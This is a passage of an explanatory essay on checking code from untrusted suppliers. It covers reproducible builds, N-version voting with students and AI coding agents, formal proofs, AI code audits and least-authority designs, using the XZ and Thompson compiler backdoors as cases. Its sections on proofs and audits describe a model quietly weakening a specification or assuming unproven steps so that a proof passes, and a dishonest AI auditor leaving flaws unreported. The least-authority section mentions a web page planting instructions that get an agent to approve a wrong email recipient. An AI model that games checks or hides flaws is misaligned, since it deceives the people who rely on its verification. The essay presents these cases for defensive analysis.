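Few organizations will ever compile a compiler twice, but many already rely on reproducible builds, a simpler related method. A package is reproducible if building the same source code in the same environment always produces exactly the same file, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains. Several people can then build the package on separate machines and compare the results. If one build server has added something, its file will differ from the others.

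Debian's *bits from the release team* (10 May 2026) announced that the project "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced, and packages that are no longer reproducible, from entering the test version of the next release. Debian accepts that there will be exceptions.

Other ecosystems are further behind, often for mundane reasons. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites an earlier study that found generally low rates of reproducibility. On PyPI, the main cause was that packages record their build time. Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) rebuilt 18,904 old versions of Android apps that had once passed the test. The share of reproducible apps had risen over the years, but old versions became harder to rebuild as the tools changed.

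Rebuilding the TanStack releases on a clean machine would have exposed the tampering, because the attacker's files would not have been in that machine's cache. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Only a rebuild from the public repository would have differed from the released version, so the usefulness of this check depends on which source is used.

Both methods show that a program matches its source, but neither detects flaws in the source. The fault in XLA was presumably in the compiler's source, in which case a perfect rebuild would have contained it too. When agent A sends the leap-day function to agent B as readable code, there is no compiled program to compare with it, and the flaw is already in what A wrote.

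### Several versions of one program

To find a flaw in the source, B could get the same function from several suppliers, run all the versions, and compare their answers. Engineers call this N-version programming. They usually run three versions and take a majority vote, so that two correct answers outvote a wrong one. The method is less useful if the versions tend to go wrong on the same inputs.

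In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

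Six versions of the program never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes resemble the missing leap day. One condition depended on whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. These mistakes occurred at both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults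 with others.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and concluded only that reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, not that using several versions is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish that versions fail independently at the reliability the most demanding systems need.

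### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose three versions each fail on 1,000 out of every million inputs (the numbers are invented). The vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong vote is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 3 in a million for p = 0.001.

Now suppose that 570 of each version's 1,000 failures are on inputs that all three versions get wrong, and that the other 430 are independent. The vote is wrong on all 570 of those inputs, and chance overlaps among the other failures add less than one more error on average.

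| | Failures of one version, per million | Failures of the vote, per million |
|---|---|---|
| No shared failures | 1,000 | 3 |
| 570 shared failures | 1,000 | 571 |

With independent failures, voting removes 99.7% of the errors. With the shared ones, it removes 43%.

A vote can also make the result worse on a particular input. If two of three agents mishandle leap days, their wrong answers outvote the correct one on 29 February.

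### Versions written by AI

N-version programming stayed rare largely because it multiplied the cost of development. AI models can now write extra versions cheaply, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 preliminary tests.

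| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, out of a million | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

The agents' programs were more often perfect, though this much-discussed problem may have been in their models' training data. Their remaining mistakes were very similar. Of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent programs, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Two of the conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

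Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. They tested every possible group of three versions and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because the worst version alone accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single version would have been about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The groups that did fail averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, so in most of them voting removed almost none of the failures caused by a shared mistake. None of the versions from OpenAI's Codex that passed the preliminary tests ever failed, so in this experiment choosing the right supplier would have worked better than voting.

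The result also holds beyond the radar problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, which is where the 570 in the example comes from. Voting among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from the same model, the figure fell to 27% for three and 24% for five.

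Using different models therefore helps, although it makes less difference than one would hope. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost none. The failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and those are the inputs for which a second opinion would be most valuable. Most of the twelve models were small or a generation or two old. The better ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models may do somewhat better, but different samples from one strong model still tended to fail together. (The five models that invented the same 104 package names are another example of the same problem.)

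### Comparing versions when the supplier is hostile

These results are about honest bugs. A planted flaw ought to be easier to expose in this way. Unrelated programmers may make the same mistake about geometry, but they are very unlikely to independently plant the same flaw, such as a self-copying backdoor. Wheeler uses this argument to defend his own method against the 1986 findings.

The argument is sound for Thompson's attack but weaker for a hostile supplier who chooses a flaw that looks like a common mistake. A supplier who leaves out 29 February, for example, can plausibly deny intent, and there is a fair chance that the honest versions will contain the same error.

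Some systems compare versions without voting. In 1986, a Swedish railway system ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. B could do the same with its door passes, calling a staff member whenever two date functions gave different answers. This catches every error as long as at least one version is right, but it only works where stopping is safe.

Neither arrangement protects against harm that doesn't change the answer. If one of three versions is a malicious package like LiteLLM 1.82.8, it can steal the machine's passwords while giving the right answer every time. The XZ backdoor handled ordinary logins normally, so a comparison could not have shown a difference until the attacker sent a command.

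### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, so n clean runs still allow a failure rate of about 3/n. Whoever writes the proof first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a chain of logical steps from the program's text to that statement. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Such a proof covers even a trigger that occurs once in 2^64 inputs, which testing is unlikely to find.

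A good specification for the date function would be "For every valid start date, the function returns a valid date one year later, counting 1 March as one year after 29 February." Any attempt to prove that A's function meets this specification would fail at 29 February, whether A forgot that day, A left it out on purpose, or an intruder deleted the lines that handled it.

A slightly different specification would let the flaw through: "If the function returns a date, that date is one year after the start date." The faulty function satisfies this specification because it returns nothing on 29 February. The proof would be valid, but B would still issue permanent passes. A hostile supplier who can write both the specification and the code can therefore easily get flawed code past a proof checker. An honest supplier who never thought of leap days could easily write the same specification.

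Wheeler's formal proof of his method shows that A corresponds to its source if B2 and A are identical. The proof assumes, among other things, that T correctly compiles the source it receives, but it cannot establish whether a particular compiler does so. Wheeler notes that any formal model has basic terms it does not define, and that the proof is only useful if those terms describe the real world accurately.

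The tools used with a proof can also undermine it. A faulty proof checker might accept a false proof. If B proves that a program's source is correct but compiles it with Thompson's compiler, the finished program still contains the backdoor. According to Wheeler's shorter paper, Goerigk argued for this reason that proofs about compilers have to extend to the machine code. Wheeler's method of compiling twice covers part of the gap, since a proof can show that the source meets the specification and the method can then show that the compiler has nothing hidden in it.

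Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, but a machine can do the finding. Wheeler used a search program called Prover9. Finding proofs is a promising job for AI models because the receiver doesn't have to trust the model. The checker rejects a proof that contains a mistake, whereas a mistake in ordinary code may go unnoticed for years.

The model that writes the proof must not also control what is being proved. Many proof systems let an author assume a statement without proving it, and a model that can't finish a proof might assume the difficult part or quietly weaken the specification. B should write or at least read the specification, list every assumption, and run the checker on its own machine. This takes a few minutes for the date function, but for a program that serves language models, it is not obvious what the complete specification would be.

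### Code audits by AI

An AI model can also read code and report what looks wrong. Reading has an advantage over testing because a flaw that rarely causes failures is no harder to see than one that often does. One of the 5,000-year faults at IBM might have been a single wrong symbol, visible to anyone reading the code. Mythos 5's skill at finding security flaws suggests that models have become good at this.

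AI auditors still miss some malicious code and flag some harmless code, as ClawHub's detectors did with skills, and they would probably do worse on a flaw like the missing leap day. An auditor can also explain away real evidence, as Claude Code did at first with the malicious commands on Callum McMahon's laptop. In a large program with few flaws, as on ClawHub, most warnings are likely to be false.

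B can reduce the false alarms by accepting a report only if it comes with an input that makes the code misbehave. For the date function, the auditor would send "29 February 2028", and B could run the function on that date in a sandbox. B would not need the auditor to be reliable, or even honest, because running the input would expose a false report. But a dishonest auditor could still leave a flaw unreported, and B would also reject reports of some real flaws. Only the attacker could have produced a login request that triggered the XZ backdoor, and the XLA fault appeared at some batch sizes but not others.

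It seems sensible to audit code with a different model from the one that wrote it. If versions of a program written by the same model tend to fail on the same edge cases, the model may well overlook those cases again when it reviews its own code. But Nogueira and colleagues did not test this, and finding a mistake may be easier than avoiding one.

### Least authority

The checks so far try to find the flaw. Another approach is to assume that there is one and limit what it can do. *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) took this as the lesson of Thompson's lecture, arguing that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do.

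Least authority means giving each piece of code only the access that its task needs. A date function needs a date but not files, a network connection or the time of day, and if it runs without them, it can't steal anything. An ordinary sandbox often surrounds a whole program, so every library inside can use whatever the program can use. That is how the compression library liblzma could replace a function in sshd, the program that handles remote logins. If sshd had run liblzma as a separate process that received compressed data and returned decompressed data, the backdoor would have had no login function to replace.

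Giving software only the access it needs limits damage from hostile suppliers, compromised suppliers and honest bugs. The malicious startup file in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, collected SSH keys that the library had no reason to read. A travel skill on ClawHub had an honest bug that let a city's name run as a command, which would have been nearly harmless if the skill had no access to a shell.

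An email tool such as postmark-mcp is a harder case because it needs to send email. But for any one message, it only needs to reach the people the user is writing to, which requires much less authority than permission to email any address.

A stricter design would split the job between two programs. The tool would take the recipient, subject and text and return a finished message, but it would have no network connection and no Postmark password. A second, small program would hold the password, compare the addresses in the finished message with those the user had approved, and send the message only if they matched. Version 1.0.16 would have failed this check on its first email, because it added a blind-copy address that nobody had approved. The check would also have stopped the email if an honest developer had left the extra address in after a test, or if someone had broken into the developer's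 account and added it.

The tool still handles the text under this design, so it could change the bank account number on an invoice before the invoice goes to the right customer. It could also hide information from earlier emails in a message to an approved recipient who is working with the attacker. Starting a fresh copy of the tool for each message would prevent this second attack, because the new copy would have no access to earlier emails.

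Somebody also has to approve the addresses. If the agent does it, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that get the agent to approve the wrong one. A user who has to confirm every message will probably soon stop reading the requests. The program that holds the password is also code from a supplier, but it is short enough that B could realistically have it audited or even prove it correct.

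Least authority, like any sandbox, does not prevent harm caused by a component's output. B's date function could run with no access to anything and still cause the program to issue a permanent pass. Thompson's compiler is the extreme case, because its output is other programs. It could carry out his whole attack without opening a network connection or reading any file it didn't need for compiling.
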